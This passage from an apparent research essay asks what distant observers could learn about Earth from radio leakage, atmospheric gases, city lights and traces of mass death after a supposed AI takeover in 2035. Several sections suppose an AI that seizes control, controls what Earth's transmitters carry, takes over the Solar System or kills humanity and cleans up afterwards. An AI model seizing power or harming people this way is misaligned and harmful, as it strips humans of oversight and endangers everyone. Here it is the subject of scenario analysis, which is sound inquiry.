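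But the airport figure is hard to reconcile with a later estimate by one of the same researchers. Garrett (2026), in *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*, puts Earth's combined leakage from phones and radar at about 400 watts per hertz at frequencies between one and two billion hertz. That adds up to 4 × 10¹¹ watts over the whole band, or 5,000 times less than the airport figure. Perhaps one figure is for brief peaks as the beams sweep past and the other is an average. The airport results were preliminary when they came out in July 2025, and Garrett still listed the full study as in preparation in May 2026, so the 200 light-year figure could change a great deal.

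If 400 watts per hertz is right, Earth is a faint radio source today. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, calculates that a large American sky survey, which observed each star for a few seconds at a time, would detect leakage at this level only from within 0.26 light-years. Longer observations can detect leakage from farther away. Garrett considers a civilization that leaks 1,000 times as much as Earth and finds that a worldwide network including the full Square Kilometre Array could detect it from about 330 light-years away after about 1,000 hours. Because detection range is proportional to the square root of power, the same observation would detect Earth from about ten light-years away.

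The observer would then have to show that the source isn't natural. A carrier is easy to recognise as artificial, because no known natural process produces a signal narrower than about a millionth of its own frequency. The combined output of millions of phone towers looks like faint static, and the Sun also emits static, often several orders of magnitude stronger. Separating the two requires linked telescopes, and the distance between them, called the baseline, sets the finest detail they can distinguish. A baseline of 100 km would be enough to see Earth and the Sun as separate sources from Barnard's Star, six light-years away. An observer about 3,300 light-years away would need a baseline of several thousand kilometres and enough sensitivity. Garrett suggests looking next for engineered features that stars don't produce, such as sharp edges where one licensed frequency band stops and another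 begins.

### Catching a beam meant for Mars

The Deep Space Network lies between radar and everyday leakage. Its beams are narrow, but they follow predictable paths. In *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025) used the network's logs from 2005 through 2024 to work out where each transmission went after it passed its target. Most spacecraft stay near the plane in which the planets orbit, so the network spent 79% of its transmission time pointing within five degrees of that plane.

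An observer was most likely to be in the network's beam when Mars lay almost directly between Earth and the observer, within two arcminutes (about a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width) of the observer's direction as seen from Earth. At such moments over those 20 years, the network was transmitting towards Mars, and so towards the observer, 77% of the time. Fan and colleagues calculate that this is 400,000 times the chance for a random observer at a random time, who would be in the beam for about a minute a year. Even observers in the narrow zone who could see Earth cross the face of the Sun were in the beam for an average of only about 13 minutes a year.

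An observer near the right plane could therefore work out the orbits of Earth and Mars, predict the next alignment and listen then. But it would have to be fairly close. Assuming a more cautious bandwidth of 1,000 Hz, Fan and colleagues find that a telescope like Green Bank could detect a typical 20-kilowatt transmission from about 23 light-years away. There are 128 known systems of stars or brown dwarfs within that distance. The logs don't include the power of each transmission, so the 77% is the chance of being in the beam, not of detecting it.

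This opportunity may not last, because space agencies are testing lasers for the same job. A laser sent through a one-metre telescope can have a beam nearly 700 times narrower than the network's narrowest radio beam, narrow enough that Mars could block it.

### What steady listening would reveal

An observer who can detect individual carriers over months could work out the length of Earth's year and day, and how fast Earth travels, from the carriers' frequencies alone. As Earth moves around the Sun, the frequency of a station at 500 million Hz would appear to drift up and down by as much as 50,000 Hz over a year, for an observer in the plane of the orbit. Earth's rotation adds a daily shift of up to about 800 Hz.

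The daily wobble also reveals each station's location. A transmitter at the equator moves fastest, and one at 60 degrees north moves half as fast, so the size of the wobble shows a station's latitude, but not its hemisphere. The times when the station appears and disappears show its longitude relative to other stations, and help determine the hemisphere unless the observer lies in the plane of the equator. With enough stations, the observer would have a rough map of Earth's transmitters, and large gaps would suggest oceans. Phone towers don't have usable carriers, but their combined power rises and falls as continents move in and out of view, and Saide and colleagues find a different pattern for each star they consider. An observer at HD 95735 would see peaks from China and North America, while the largest contribution seen from Barnard's Star would come from western Europe.

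These patterns come from geometry and would look the same if every tower transmitted at constant power, but real towers transmit more when more people use them. An observer could separate the two effects by their timing. The geometric pattern repeats every 23 hours and 56 minutes, the time Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars, while human activity follows the 24-hour solar day. The two cycles drift apart by four minutes a day, so after a year of listening the observer could tell how much of the variation followed local time on the ground. A seven-day cycle would be even more interesting, because Earth's rotation and orbit don't produce one.

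It is less clear how the observer would interpret these signals. Sheikh and colleagues suggest that the observer might mistake planetary radar for communication with spacecraft, or wonder whether humans can sense radio waves with their bodies.

### Hearing a signal and reading it

All the ranges so far are for detecting a signal. Reading its content is much harder, because the observer can no longer average over an hour. A video signal changes millions of times a second, and the observer has to detect each change separately.

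Suppose the Deep Space Network transmits its 420 billion watts as either a pure tone 1 Hz wide or a video signal 5 million Hz wide, and the observer has the same Square Kilometre Array as before.

| Task | Bandwidth | Averaging time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the tone | 1 Hz | 1 hour | 550 light-years |
| Notice that there is a video signal | 5 million Hz | 1 hour | 12 light-years |
| Read the video | 5 million Hz | 0.2 millionths of a second | 0.03 light-years |

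The last distance is about 2,000 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. An observer 550 light-years away would need 300 million times the collecting area to watch the video, or about ten million square kilometres of dish, roughly the area of Canada. A good error-correcting code would reduce the required area somewhat, but only for an observer who knew the code.

An observer who doesn't know how humans encode their signals would also find them harder to detect. Garrett explains that a receiver is most sensitive when it can compare incoming signals with the exact form of the signal it is designed to detect. Phones can do this because engineers agreed on the form in advance. An outsider would have to search through an enormous number of possible forms, which Garrett considers too much computation for large searches with human computers. Much of today's traffic is also encrypted. And since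 phone companies reuse the same frequencies in every city, the observer would receive thousands of overlapping conversations unless its telescope could tell the cities apart.

All of this is possible for a Type II civilization. It could start with old television, because analogue broadcasts were simple, powerful and unencrypted. With a telescope the size of a continent, it might watch the news from the 1960s. It would learn far more about how humans lived than it could from any measurement of power or frequency, but only about a period long before any AI could have taken over. For the years that matter to the reputation argument, it would have to rely on digital signals, and a superintelligence in control of the transmitters could decide what they carried.

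### What silence would mean

Better technology is already making some of Earth's radio signals disappear, though an observer who had followed them for decades might naturally assume that something had happened to the people who made them. Fibre-optic cable leaks no radio into space. Digital transmitters need less power than the analogue ones they replace and spread it more widely. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) predicts that the shift to low-power, broadband systems at higher frequencies will continue. Most human searches still look for the older kind of signal.

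Such changes can be abrupt. On 12 June 2009, hundreds of television stations in the United States switched off their analogue transmitters. To a distant observer tracking the carriers, a large part of a continent would seem to have stopped broadcasting overnight, although the stations were still broadcasting digitally and viewers with older sets had bought converter boxes to receive the signal.

The strongest signals are even less help to a distant observer. The brightest transmissions that humans have ever aimed at the sky ended when Arecibo's telescope collapsed in December 2020, without any catastrophe for humanity. Hardly any observers could have noticed the loss, because a given star had only ever been in the beam for moments. The Deep Space Network's transmissions reached only about 15% of the sky in the 20 years that Fan and colleagues examined, so an observer elsewhere would normally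 have heard nothing from it.

Silence is more informative when an observer has been detecting many kinds of transmitter and they all stop at once. A switch to cable television would reduce broadcasting but wouldn't lead airports to turn off their radars. If radar, broadcasting and phone towers all went quiet within a month, a technical upgrade would be a poor explanation. As with city lights going out, though, the observer couldn't tell a disaster from an AI that had moved everything to fibre and treated people very well. An efficient superintelligence might have little use for leaky transmitters whether its plans were good or bad.

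### What radio can answer

1. **Is there technology?** Yes, and this is what radio does best. Even at 1,300 light-years, an observer could detect phone towers in an hour with about 87,000 square kilometres of collecting area, slightly more than the area of Austria. That is far beyond human means, but modest for a Type II civilization. A single carrier would settle the question, provided that the observer is near enough for the signal to have reached it.
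2. **Are the humans alive?** Only indirectly. Power that follows a 24-hour day and a seven-day week is some evidence of people with habits, but software could keep the same schedule.
3. **How many are there?** Radio gives a poor estimate, because transmitters track wealth and technology as well as people. In the database that Saide and colleagues used, Dhaka, then the world's most densely populated city, had 82,833 towers, but only 2,401 of them were 4G. An observer who could detect only 4G would miss most of the city's network.
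4. **How do they live?** The map shows that transmitters cluster in cities, and changes over decades would show how quickly technology spreads. Whether the people in those cities are free, or even comfortable, would have to come from the content of the signals.
5. **Who is responsible?** Power and frequency say nothing about who controls a transmitter. An observer who could read the signals might find a claim of responsibility, but it would have no independent way to check it by radio.

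## Reading the atmosphere and the city lights

Each gas absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths, so sunlight that has passed through Earth's air is dimmer at those wavelengths. An observer who measures the spectrum of that light, or how bright it is at each wavelength, can work out which gases the air contains and roughly how much of each. Engines, factories and farms have changed the air over the whole planet, so the observer could detect their effects even if no one on Earth had aimed a transmitter at it.

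### Two ways to get a spectrum

One way to study Earth's atmosphere is to wait for a transit, when Earth passes in front of the Sun. Earth then blocks about 0.008% of the Sun's light, and a little light filters through the thin ring of air around the planet's edge. The observer compares the Sun's spectrum during the transit with its spectrum at other times, and the difference shows what the air absorbed. Even if the ring is taken to be 40 km high, it covers only about a millionth of the Sun's disc.

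Transits are also rare, since Earth crosses the Sun only once a year. *Which Stars Can See Earth as a Transiting Exoplanet?* (Kaltenegger and Pepper, 2020) gives the longest possible crossing as 12.6 hours. At that length, an observer would need about 24 years to collect 300 hours of data.

Observers can see Earth transit the Sun only if they are almost exactly in the plane of Earth's orbit, within a strip of sky 0.528 degrees wide, about as wide as the Sun looks from Earth. This strip, the Earth transit zone, covers 1/217 of the sky. In *Past, Present and Future Stars That Can See Earth*, Kaltenegger and Faherty (2021) searched a catalogue of about 302,000 stars and similar objects within 326 light-years and found 1,402 in the zone today, almost exactly the share that geometry predicts. Only 46 of them are within about 100 light-years, close enough for Earth's radio signals to have reached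 them.

The list changes because stars move. Kaltenegger and Faherty found another 313 stars that were in the zone at some point in the past 5,000 years but have since left, which makes 1,715 stars from which Earth's transits are or once were visible. A further 319 will enter in the next 5,000 years, for a total of 2,034. An observer at Ross 128, 11 light-years away, could have watched transits for about 2,200 years but lost the view around 1120, long before Earth had any industry to detect. Teegarden's Star, 12.5 light-years away, enters the zone around 2050. Wolf 359, 7.9 light-years away, will stay in the zone until about 2450, so an observer there could use transits to compare Earth before and after a takeover in 2035.

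The other way is direct imaging, which works from any direction. The observer blocks the Sun's light and collects the light from Earth. This is hard because in visible light Earth is roughly ten billion times fainter than the Sun. NASA plans to do it for at least 25 potentially habitable planets with the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope with a mirror 6 to 8 metres across that could launch in the 2040s. A European concept, the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets (LIFE), would instead study the heat that planets give off. It would combine the light from several telescopes flying in formation so that the star's light cancels out.

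### Nitrogen dioxide

Nitrogen dioxide, a brownish pollutant from engines and power plants, has received more attention for this purpose than any other industrial gas. In *Nitrogen Dioxide Pollution as a Signature of Extraterrestrial Technology*, Kopparapu, Arney and colleagues (2021) put human emissions of nitrogen oxides at 32 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, compared with about 10.6 million tonnes from soil bacteria and lightning. Nitrogen dioxide absorbs violet, blue and near-ultraviolet light, which few other gases in Earth's air absorb.

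Nitrogen dioxide usually lasts between a few hours and a few days in the lower atmosphere. Sunlight splits it into nitric oxide and an oxygen atom, but ozone turns the nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide, so this cycle removes none of it. Some of the nitrogen dioxide reacts with hydroxyl, a short-lived fragment of water, to form nitric acid, which rain washes out. Because the gas is removed so quickly, its level changes soon after human activity does. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it fell by 20 to 40% over cities.

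Kopparapu and colleagues calculated that a telescope with a 15-metre mirror could detect today's level of nitrogen dioxide from 33 light-years away in about 400 hours, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5. Sheikh and colleagues adapted this result to a 6-metre space telescope observing for 300 hours. Assuming nitrogen dioxide at its 1980 peak, they got a maximum distance of 5.7 light-years. Alpha Centauri is the only star system within that range.

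This figure is less certain than it looks. Both calculations assume a cloudless sky, but clouds cover most of Earth at any moment and would hide some of the gas. Fine particles about half a micrometre across can also absorb light in nearly the same pattern as the gas. Either effect would shorten the range or weaken the conclusion.

The assumed peak is also doubtful. Sheikh and colleagues describe 113 parts per billion as the highest global concentration, while Kopparapu and colleagues give a typical range of 0.01 to 5 parts per billion, with the higher values in cities. The 113 figure comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose *Nitrogen Dioxide Trends* covers only monitors in the United States. According to an earlier EPA report, the agency's one-hour series back to 1980 uses near-peak readings from just 29 sites. The series shows that American air was much dirtier in 1980,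 but it is weak evidence for concentrations across the planet.

On the other hand, simple scaling gives a longer range. If the random arrival of photons is the main source of noise, range grows in proportion to the mirror's diameter and to the square root of the observing time. Going from 15 metres and 400 hours to 6 metres and 300 hours then reduces 33 light-years to

$$33 \times \frac{6}{15} \times \sqrt{\frac{300}{400}} \approx 11\ \text{light-years}$$

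at today's level, and the range would be about three times as long if there were three times as much of the gas. Sheikh and colleagues don't give the formula behind their 5.7 light-years, and they may have allowed for other kinds of noise. The true range could easily be a few times longer or shorter.

The exact figure matters less for a more advanced observer. Even on the 5.7 light-year estimate, a mirror about 1.4 km across could make the same detection from 1,300 light-years away in the same 300 hours. Humans can't build a mirror that large, but a Type II civilization presumably could.

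### What chlorofluorocarbons add

Nitrogen dioxide has natural sources such as lightning and bacteria, so an observer who detects it still has to show that they couldn't produce that much. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are much better evidence of industry. According to *Detectability of Chlorofluorocarbons in the Atmospheres of Habitable M-dwarf Planets* (2022), humans are the only known source on Earth of the two main ones, CFC-11 and CFC-12, though another planet might conceivably produce them without technology.

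They are harder to detect, though. They absorb mainly in the mid-infrared, beyond the range of the Habitable Worlds Observatory, and some of their absorption overlaps with that of methane and ammonia. *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases* (2023) describes a favourable case in which the James Webb Space Telescope could detect CFC-11 in about 1.2 days, on a planet that has ten times Earth's level of the gas and orbits a white dwarf. A white dwarf is the remnant of a dead star and is only about as big as Earth. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so the same ring of air would block a roughly 12,000 times smaller share of the Sun's light.

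Industrial gases also last for very different lengths of time. The table shows how much of each would remain if all production stopped and nobody cleaned the air.

| Gas | Typical lifetime in the air | Left after 100 years | Left after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide | Hours to days | None of the industrial share | None of the industrial share |
| CFC-11 | About 50 years | 14% | 0.005% |
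| CFC-12 | About 100 years | 37% | 0.7% |
| Sulphur hexafluoride, tetrafluoromethane | 1,000 years or more | At least 90% | At least 61% |

An observer who found CFCs but no excess nitrogen dioxide could conclude that Earth had recently had industry and that large-scale burning had stopped. It could also estimate when CFC production ended from the ratio of CFC-12 to CFC-11. That ratio is now about 2.3, and it would rise to about 6 after a century without production because CFC-11 disappears faster. The ratio would not show why production stopped. Humans are already phasing out CFCs by international agreement, and an AI that switched to cleaner machines would leave the same trace as one that shut down human industry.

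### City lights

City lights suggest that a planet has inhabitants who want to see at night. Many street lamps use sodium vapour, which shines at a few sharp wavelengths that a habitable planet is unlikely to produce naturally. An observer can look for those wavelengths in the light from Earth's night side.

The light from Earth's cities is extremely faint. Sheikh and colleagues assume that bright city centres cover 0.05% of Earth's surface. With 300 hours on a 6-metre space telescope, an observer could detect their lights from at most 0.036 light-years away, or about 2,300 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. That is less than a hundredth of the way to the nearest star. To detect them from 1,300 light-years away in the same time, the observer would need a mirror about 220 km across.

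Studies that find city lights detectable from farther away usually assume much bigger cities. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) finds that the largest version of LUVOIR, an earlier NASA telescope concept, could detect city lights on Proxima Centauri b, the nearest known exoplanet, in 100 hours if cities covered 0.6% of its surface, 12 times Earth's share. Vidal and colleagues report that the lights there would have to be 500 times as strong as Earth's for the James Webb telescope to detect them.

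An observer could also track the planet's total brightness along its orbit. *Detection Technique for Artificially-Illuminated Objects in the Outer Solar System and Beyond* (2011) notes that artificial light should look strongest when the night side faces the observer, whereas reflected sunlight is strongest when the day side does. But this test requires a night side about as bright as the day side, and clouds would disturb the pattern.

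As with radio, better technology can make the signal disappear. Many cities are replacing sodium lamps with LEDs, which spread their light over a wide range of wavelengths. An observer tracking only sodium light would lose sight of Earth's cities even if their streets stayed just as bright.

### Ten futures for Earth

All of these signs are evidence of technology, but an observer would also have to learn something about the society that produces them. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) comes closest to testing this. It describes ten detailed futures for Earth 1,000 years ahead and estimates how each would look from a distance. The technosphere is the physical part of a civilization's technology, from cities to satellites.

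They started with society. Resources could be scarce or abundant; one ruler, a few people, everyone or nobody could hold power; and society could be hierarchical or egalitarian. This gave 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. They rejected every combination with a pair of features they judged inconsistent, such as a single ruler and an egalitarian society. Three were left: scarcity with one ruler, scarcity with a few people in power, and abundance with everyone in power.

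They treated technology the same way. Five choices covered how far technology and nature overlap, where most of the machinery is, whether anyone planned it, whether machines can act without human involvement, and how small the smallest connected parts are. They kept 11 of the 360 combinations, which fell into six groups. In one group, people live in parallel with machines that largely run themselves. In another, the technology leaves Earth altogether. They then matched the three societies with the six groups and dropped the pairs that didn't fit together, which left ten futures out of an original 5,760.

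The language model Claude drafted the descriptions and gave arguments for and against each pairing. The researchers corrected its mistakes and made the decisions. For each future, they then worked out how people would meet their basic needs, how many people there would be and how they would use the land.

The gases follow from those numbers by a simple rule. In the future called Golden Age, about 10 billion people live with 5.5 times today's urban area. The population is 1.27 times today's, and the average of 1.27 and 5.5 is about 3.4, so industrial pollution is 3.4 times today's. Before farming, the air held about 0.1 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides, and today it holds about 2. The Golden Age level is therefore

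$$0.1 + 3.4 \times (2 - 0.1) \approx 6.6\ \text{parts per billion}.$$

In this formula, politics affects the air only through the population, land use and clean-up efforts that the researchers wrote into each story. The exercise can therefore show that two very different societies might look the same, but it can't show how often an observer would guess right.

The table compares five of the futures with Earth today.

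| Future | Who rules | Technology | Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Nitrogen oxides (parts per billion) | City lights (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth today | A few | Present-day | 420 | 2 | 1 |
| Golden Age | Everyone | Abundance for all; small settlements in space | 750 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Ouroboros | A few | Repeated growth and collapse; bunkers for the elite | 1,400 | 15 | 0.004 |
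| Living with the Land | A few | Simple tools and crafts; no radio | 290 | 0.17 | 0.025 |
| Restoration | Everyone | Simple local technology that repairs nature after a collapse | 350 | 1.1 | 0.0004 |
| Deus Ex Machina | Everyone | An AI civilization spreads through the Solar System and leaves Earth to humans | 280 | 0.1 | 0 |

Life in Golden Age is very different from life in Ouroboros. In Golden Age, everyone has the resources they need and power is widely shared. In Ouroboros, oligarchs take over after an AI catastrophe and extract what they can from Earth, while most people hope that technology will keep things stable. Yet both look like a somewhat dirtier version of Earth today, and their levels of the two gases differ by only about a factor of two. An observer who measured 1,400 parts per million of carbon dioxide could not infer from it that oligarchs were in charge. Their city lights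 differ more than a thousandfold, but a telescope of the kind humans plan to build would detect neither.

Living with the Land has about 400 million people and Restoration has about 4 billion. They also have different kinds of government, but both would be hard to recognise as technological.

### Three futures that look like an Earth without industry

In three of the ten futures (Deus Ex Machina, Out of Eden and Transhumanism), Earth's air has exactly the same composition as before farming began. In Out of Eden, opponents of technology have restored Earth, while supporters of technology live elsewhere in the Solar System. In Transhumanism, people have cleaned Earth's air and made Mars habitable. About 40 billion people live in the Solar System in that future. A distant observer could not detect them from the gases in Earth's air, but might detect them from city lights 450 times as strong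 as today's. The other two futures have no visible lights on Earth.

The Deus Ex Machina scenario is close to what supporters of the reputation argument hope for. The AI takes the rest of the Solar System but leaves humans Earth and technology that gives everyone plenty without disturbing nature. An observer who studied only Earth's air and lights would see a living planet with no sign of people, and would see much the same if the AI had killed everyone and cleaned up afterwards.

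Haqq-Misra and colleagues deliberately excluded extinction from their futures. Each one assumes that humans have survived, and the researchers leave planets with only the remains of a dead civilization for later work. The futures can show that a thriving humanity may be invisible, but they can't be used to compare it with an extinct one.

An equally important gap is that the consistency check removed every future that combined abundance with rule by one or a few. A superintelligence that runs a rich world by itself, whether kindly or cruelly, would be one such future. That choice may be reasonable for human institutions, which were the study's focus, but it leaves out the main case an observer would want to judge.

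What remains might even mislead an observer into taking clean air as a sign of good government. The four futures with the most nitrogen oxides all have scarcity and rule by one or a few, while the three with perfectly clean air all have abundance and shared power. But the air is clean in those three because the researchers wrote clean-up technology into the stories, and they warn that how often a feature appears in their set is not evidence of how common it would be. An AI could also clean the air for reasons unrelated to human welfare.

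### What each telescope would find

The same researchers later simulated each future Earth's spectrum as seen from 33 light-years away to find out which instruments could detect these futures (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis, 2025, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*).

With the Habitable Worlds Observatory, an observer might detect raised levels of carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide together in seven of the ten futures. The figure in the paper's abstract is up to eight, but the eighth appears to be Transhumanism, which would show only its lights. The signal is strong in only three: Big Brother is Watching, where an autocrat rules a mostly urban Earth; Wild West, where competition for scarce resources has intensified; and Sword of Damocles, where the masses labour to maintain a fragile, heavily engineered planet. These results are provisional because the simulation assumes that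 nitrogen dioxide is equally concentrated at every height, which exaggerates its signal, and because nobody has yet calculated whether a 6-metre telescope could detect even today's level at that distance.

City lights might be detectable in two futures, Big Brother is Watching and Transhumanism. Radio telescopes would probably confirm only these two, because both civilizations run powerful beacons to attract attention.

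Ten days of observation with LIFE could reveal CFCs in five futures and a group of farming gases in two of those. Golden Age and Ouroboros would both show CFCs, but only Ouroboros would clearly show the farming gases. An observer could then tell the two apart, but would learn only that Ouroboros farms more.

None of these instruments would find anything artificial in Deus Ex Machina or Out of Eden. Although the machines in Deus Ex Machina have cooled Venus from about 470°C to 27°C with giant sunshades, the Habitable Worlds Observatory wouldn't show clear evidence of technology there. Detecting either future would take something like a solar gravitational lens, which could reveal large structures on the neighbouring planets. For Living with the Land and Restoration, Haqq-Misra and colleagues think sending a probe may be the only way to be sure.

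### Recklessness or terraforming

Watching for decades would help an observer recognise technology, because how fast an atmosphere changes can reveal more than the level of any gas. Sheikh and colleagues note that humans are releasing carbon dioxide about ten times as fast as natural sources did during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a sudden warming about 56 million years ago that involved one of the fastest natural releases in recent geological history. But the observations wouldn't show what anyone intended.

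In the ten futures, the same gases appear both as pollution and as a deliberate way to change a planet's climate. In the Sword of Damocles future, industrial greenhouse gases pollute Earth while people release similar gases on Mars to warm it. In the three most polluted futures, people also add sulphur dioxide to Earth's upper atmosphere to keep the planet from overheating. An observer could see the sulphur dioxide as evidence of carelessness, because people let the pollution get so bad, or of careful management, because they kept the temperature under control.

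Sheikh and colleagues find the same ambiguity in Earth's actual record. The rapid rise of nitrogen dioxide, CFCs and other gases could look like either reckless industrialization or coordinated terraforming. The damage to the ozone layer and its later recovery would at least suggest that someone understood what was happening. An observer who settled on terraforming might believe that a single plan governed Earth long before 2035, and so might see nothing new when an AI took control.

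## Telling whether humanity is still alive

Suppose the AI that takes control in 2035 kills everyone within a few weeks. This should be easier to notice from far away than anything else it could do to humans, so an observer who missed it would have little hope of learning anything subtler.

*Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) uses Earth to work out what astronomers might see if a civilization on another planet wiped itself out. It considers only self-inflicted, technically plausible causes that would destroy the whole civilization. AI takeover isn't among them, and the paper remarks only that a technological singularity would transform a civilization more than kill it. But an AI could use several of the weapons the paper does consider, and the bodies, fallout and dust would look the same whoever was responsible.

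### What the bodies would release

Bacteria that decompose a body without oxygen give off methanethiol, a sulphur gas with no known source other than life. Stevens and colleagues estimate that if a pandemic killed every human, the bodies would release roughly 10⁸ kg of methanethiol over about a year. They start from 5.6 × 10¹¹ kg of dry human matter, take up to 1% of it to be sulphur, and assume that a tenth of the sulphur ends up in methanethiol. The starting mass is too high, at nearly 80 kg of dry matter per person, but the estimate is so rough that this hardly matters.

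Sunlight soon breaks methanethiol down into products that include ethane, which an observer could look for by its infrared absorption. But ethane lasts less than a year in air like Earth's, so the observer would have to be looking in the right year. Scavengers would weaken the signal further by eating some of the bodies before they decayed. If the virus also killed all other animals, the decay would take about 30 years and produce around 10¹¹ kg of methanethiol. In that case, Stevens and colleagues think an observer might detect the ethane for years.

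Of the gases from decay, they consider methane the most promising, but human deaths alone would add little. A person contains roughly 10 kg of carbon, so even if all the carbon in eight billion bodies became methane, it would add about 110 million tonnes to the 5.4 billion tonnes already in the air, a rise of 2%. Living humans have a much larger effect. *Disruption of a Planetary Nitrogen Cycle as Evidence of Extraterrestrial Agriculture* (Haqq-Misra, Fauchez and colleagues, 2022) attributes about 70% of methane emissions to human activity, including cattle, rice fields, landfills and energy use. Methane lasts about a decade in the air, so if all these sources stopped at once when humanity died out, the level would fall by about 7% in the first year, more than offsetting the rise from decay.

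### What a nuclear war would look like

Stevens and colleagues put the world's nuclear arsenal at the equivalent of 6 billion tonnes of TNT, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ joules. If all of it exploded at once, the gamma-ray flash would be over within milliseconds. They compare it with a gamma-ray burst, an enormous explosion in a distant galaxy that satellites near Earth can detect. The flash would look as bright as a relatively nearby burst only at about eight times the Earth–Sun distance, which is closer than Saturn. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so a war would need about a billion times the energy to look that bright from the nearest star. Sheikh and colleagues point out that Earth's atmosphere blocks gamma rays from space. It would also absorb most of the flash from weapons that exploded near the ground, so the energy needed would be even greater.

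Fallout might be visible for longer. Its radiation strips electrons from atoms in the air, and Stevens and colleagues expect this to brighten the airglow, the faint light the upper atmosphere gives off at night. They predict that a green wavelength emitted by oxygen would become ten times as bright and stay bright for several years. They think an instrument modestly more sensitive than those of 2015 might detect it.

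One step behind this prediction is wrong. To estimate the fallout, they spread the arsenal evenly over all land and get one 25-kilotonne weapon per square kilometre. Their own figures give

$$\frac{6\times10^{9}\ \text{tonnes}}{1.5\times10^{8}\ \text{km}^2} = 40\ \text{tonnes per km}^2.$$

The paper gives 10¹¹ joules beside the 25 kilotonnes, but that energy is equivalent to about 24 tonnes of TNT, so "kilotonnes" seems to be a mistake for "tonnes". Either way, the true density is at least 600 times lower than the paper describes.

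The tenfold brightening is extrapolated from high-altitude nuclear tests, which raised the number of free electrons in the nearby air severalfold, rather than calculated from that density. It assumes that the whole planet would respond in a similar way, which would be plausible with a Hiroshima-sized bomb on every square kilometre but not with 40 tonnes. If the extra glow were proportional to the fallout, it would shrink from nine times the normal brightness to about 1.4% of it, well within the airglow's ordinary variation. Radiation near the Soviet test site used for comparison fell to background levels in about 100 days, which makes several years of glow harder to believe.

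Distant observers would have a better chance of detecting ozone loss. Nuclear fireballs make nitrogen oxides, and large explosions carry them up to the ozone layer, where they destroy ozone. The paper's figure of 5,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides per kilotonne of explosive yield is also too high, because making that much nitric oxide would take more than three times the energy of the explosion. About 5,000 tonnes per megatonne is right. The whole arsenal would then produce some 30 million tonnes, less than half of what human activity releases in a year, though much of it would reach the ozone layer, where it does the most damage.

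Dust and smoke from the war would make the atmosphere several times more opaque for several years and hide the other signs. A large asteroid impact could also darken the sky, and an observer who first looked at Earth after the war would take it for a dusty planet. Stevens and colleagues therefore require several independent signs in quick succession, on a planet whose air the observer had previously seen clear. Since the flash is out of range and the airglow is doubtful, the observer would have only ozone loss and dust, and an impact could probably cause both.

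### Signs that last longer

The study also covers causes that leave traces for much longer. The durations below are its own estimates.

| Cause | Sign | How long it lasts | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Ethane and methane from decay | 1–30 years | Other changes in a planet's life |
| Nuclear war | Flash, airglow, ozone loss, dust | Up to 5 years | An asteroid impact, for the dust |
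| Runaway self-copying machines | Fine artificial sand over the land | More than 1,000 years | Natural deserts, at low precision |
| Industrial pollution | Chlorofluorocarbons | 10–100,000 years | A living civilization, past or present polluter |
| Colliding satellites | A ring of debris around the planet | Less than 100,000 years | A natural ring, or survivors who gave up spaceflight |
| Destruction of the planet | A ring of debris around the star | Less than 100,000 years | A collision between planets |

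Stevens and colleagues classify almost all of these as possible signs of either a living or a dead civilization. The exception is the self-copying machines, which they call "grey goo". By the estimate they use, such machines could convert a quarter of Earth's living matter within weeks. The remains would cover the land like sand, and the planet would brighten sharply when sunlight struck it from the observer's direction, because the grains would then hide their own shadows. The Moon brightens by about 40% for the same reason. Rivers would take several thousand years to wash the sand out to sea.

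That would be strong evidence of a catastrophe, but an AI that wanted to use Earth's matter would have little reason to leave it as sand. If the AI dismantled the whole planet, an observer who had known about Earth would at least know that nobody still lived there.

### The deaths after 1492

Real events give a better sense of how much mass death changes the air. After Europeans reached the Americas in 1492, the diseases they brought killed most of the people who lived there. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 published regional estimates to put the 1492 population at 60.5 million. They found that about 90% died over the next century, roughly a tenth of humanity.

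Each person had used about one hectare of land, so wild vegetation grew back over some 56 million hectares, about the area of France. The new growth took up 7.4 billion tonnes of carbon, enough to lower atmospheric carbon dioxide by 3.5 parts per million. Antarctic ice records a total fall of 7 to 10 parts per million in the late 1500s and early 1600s. Koch and colleagues can account for 47 to 67% of that fall when they include feedbacks and changes in land use elsewhere.

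The estimate depends heavily on how much land each person used. Earlier models assumed between 0.18 and 6.25 hectares, and their estimates of carbon uptake range from about 0.01 to 40 billion tonnes. Fossil pollen also provides evidence against a sudden regrowth of forest. In *Widespread reforestation before European influence on Amazonia*, Bush, Nascimento and colleagues (2021) found no simultaneous return of forest across 39 Amazonian sites after European contact. People had abandoned most of the sites 300 to 600 years before contact.

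Even the shape of the dip is disputed. *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact* (King, Bauska and colleagues, 2024) presents measurements from a new Antarctic ice core and concludes that a sharp minimum around 1610 in an older record may come from a few faulty data points. The paper reports a slow decline in CO2 of about 0.5 parts per million per decade between 1516 and 1670. This decline is consistent with regrowth on abandoned land if people had used a lot of it, about seven hectares each. But a cooling climate could also have contributed, and the paper leaves the cause open.

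Light from those years is now passing stars roughly 360 to 510 light-years away. An observer there would have to detect a change of about 1.2% in carbon dioxide, spread over a century or more. To meet the usual five-standard-deviation threshold, they would need to measure the gas to within about a quarter of a percent, far more precisely than any planned telescope could. Explaining the change would be harder still. Scientists on Earth still disagree about its cause, even with ice cores, pollen counts and Spanish tax records. Sheikh and colleagues report a similar debate over whether early farmers were changing the atmosphere 6,000 to 7,000 years ago.

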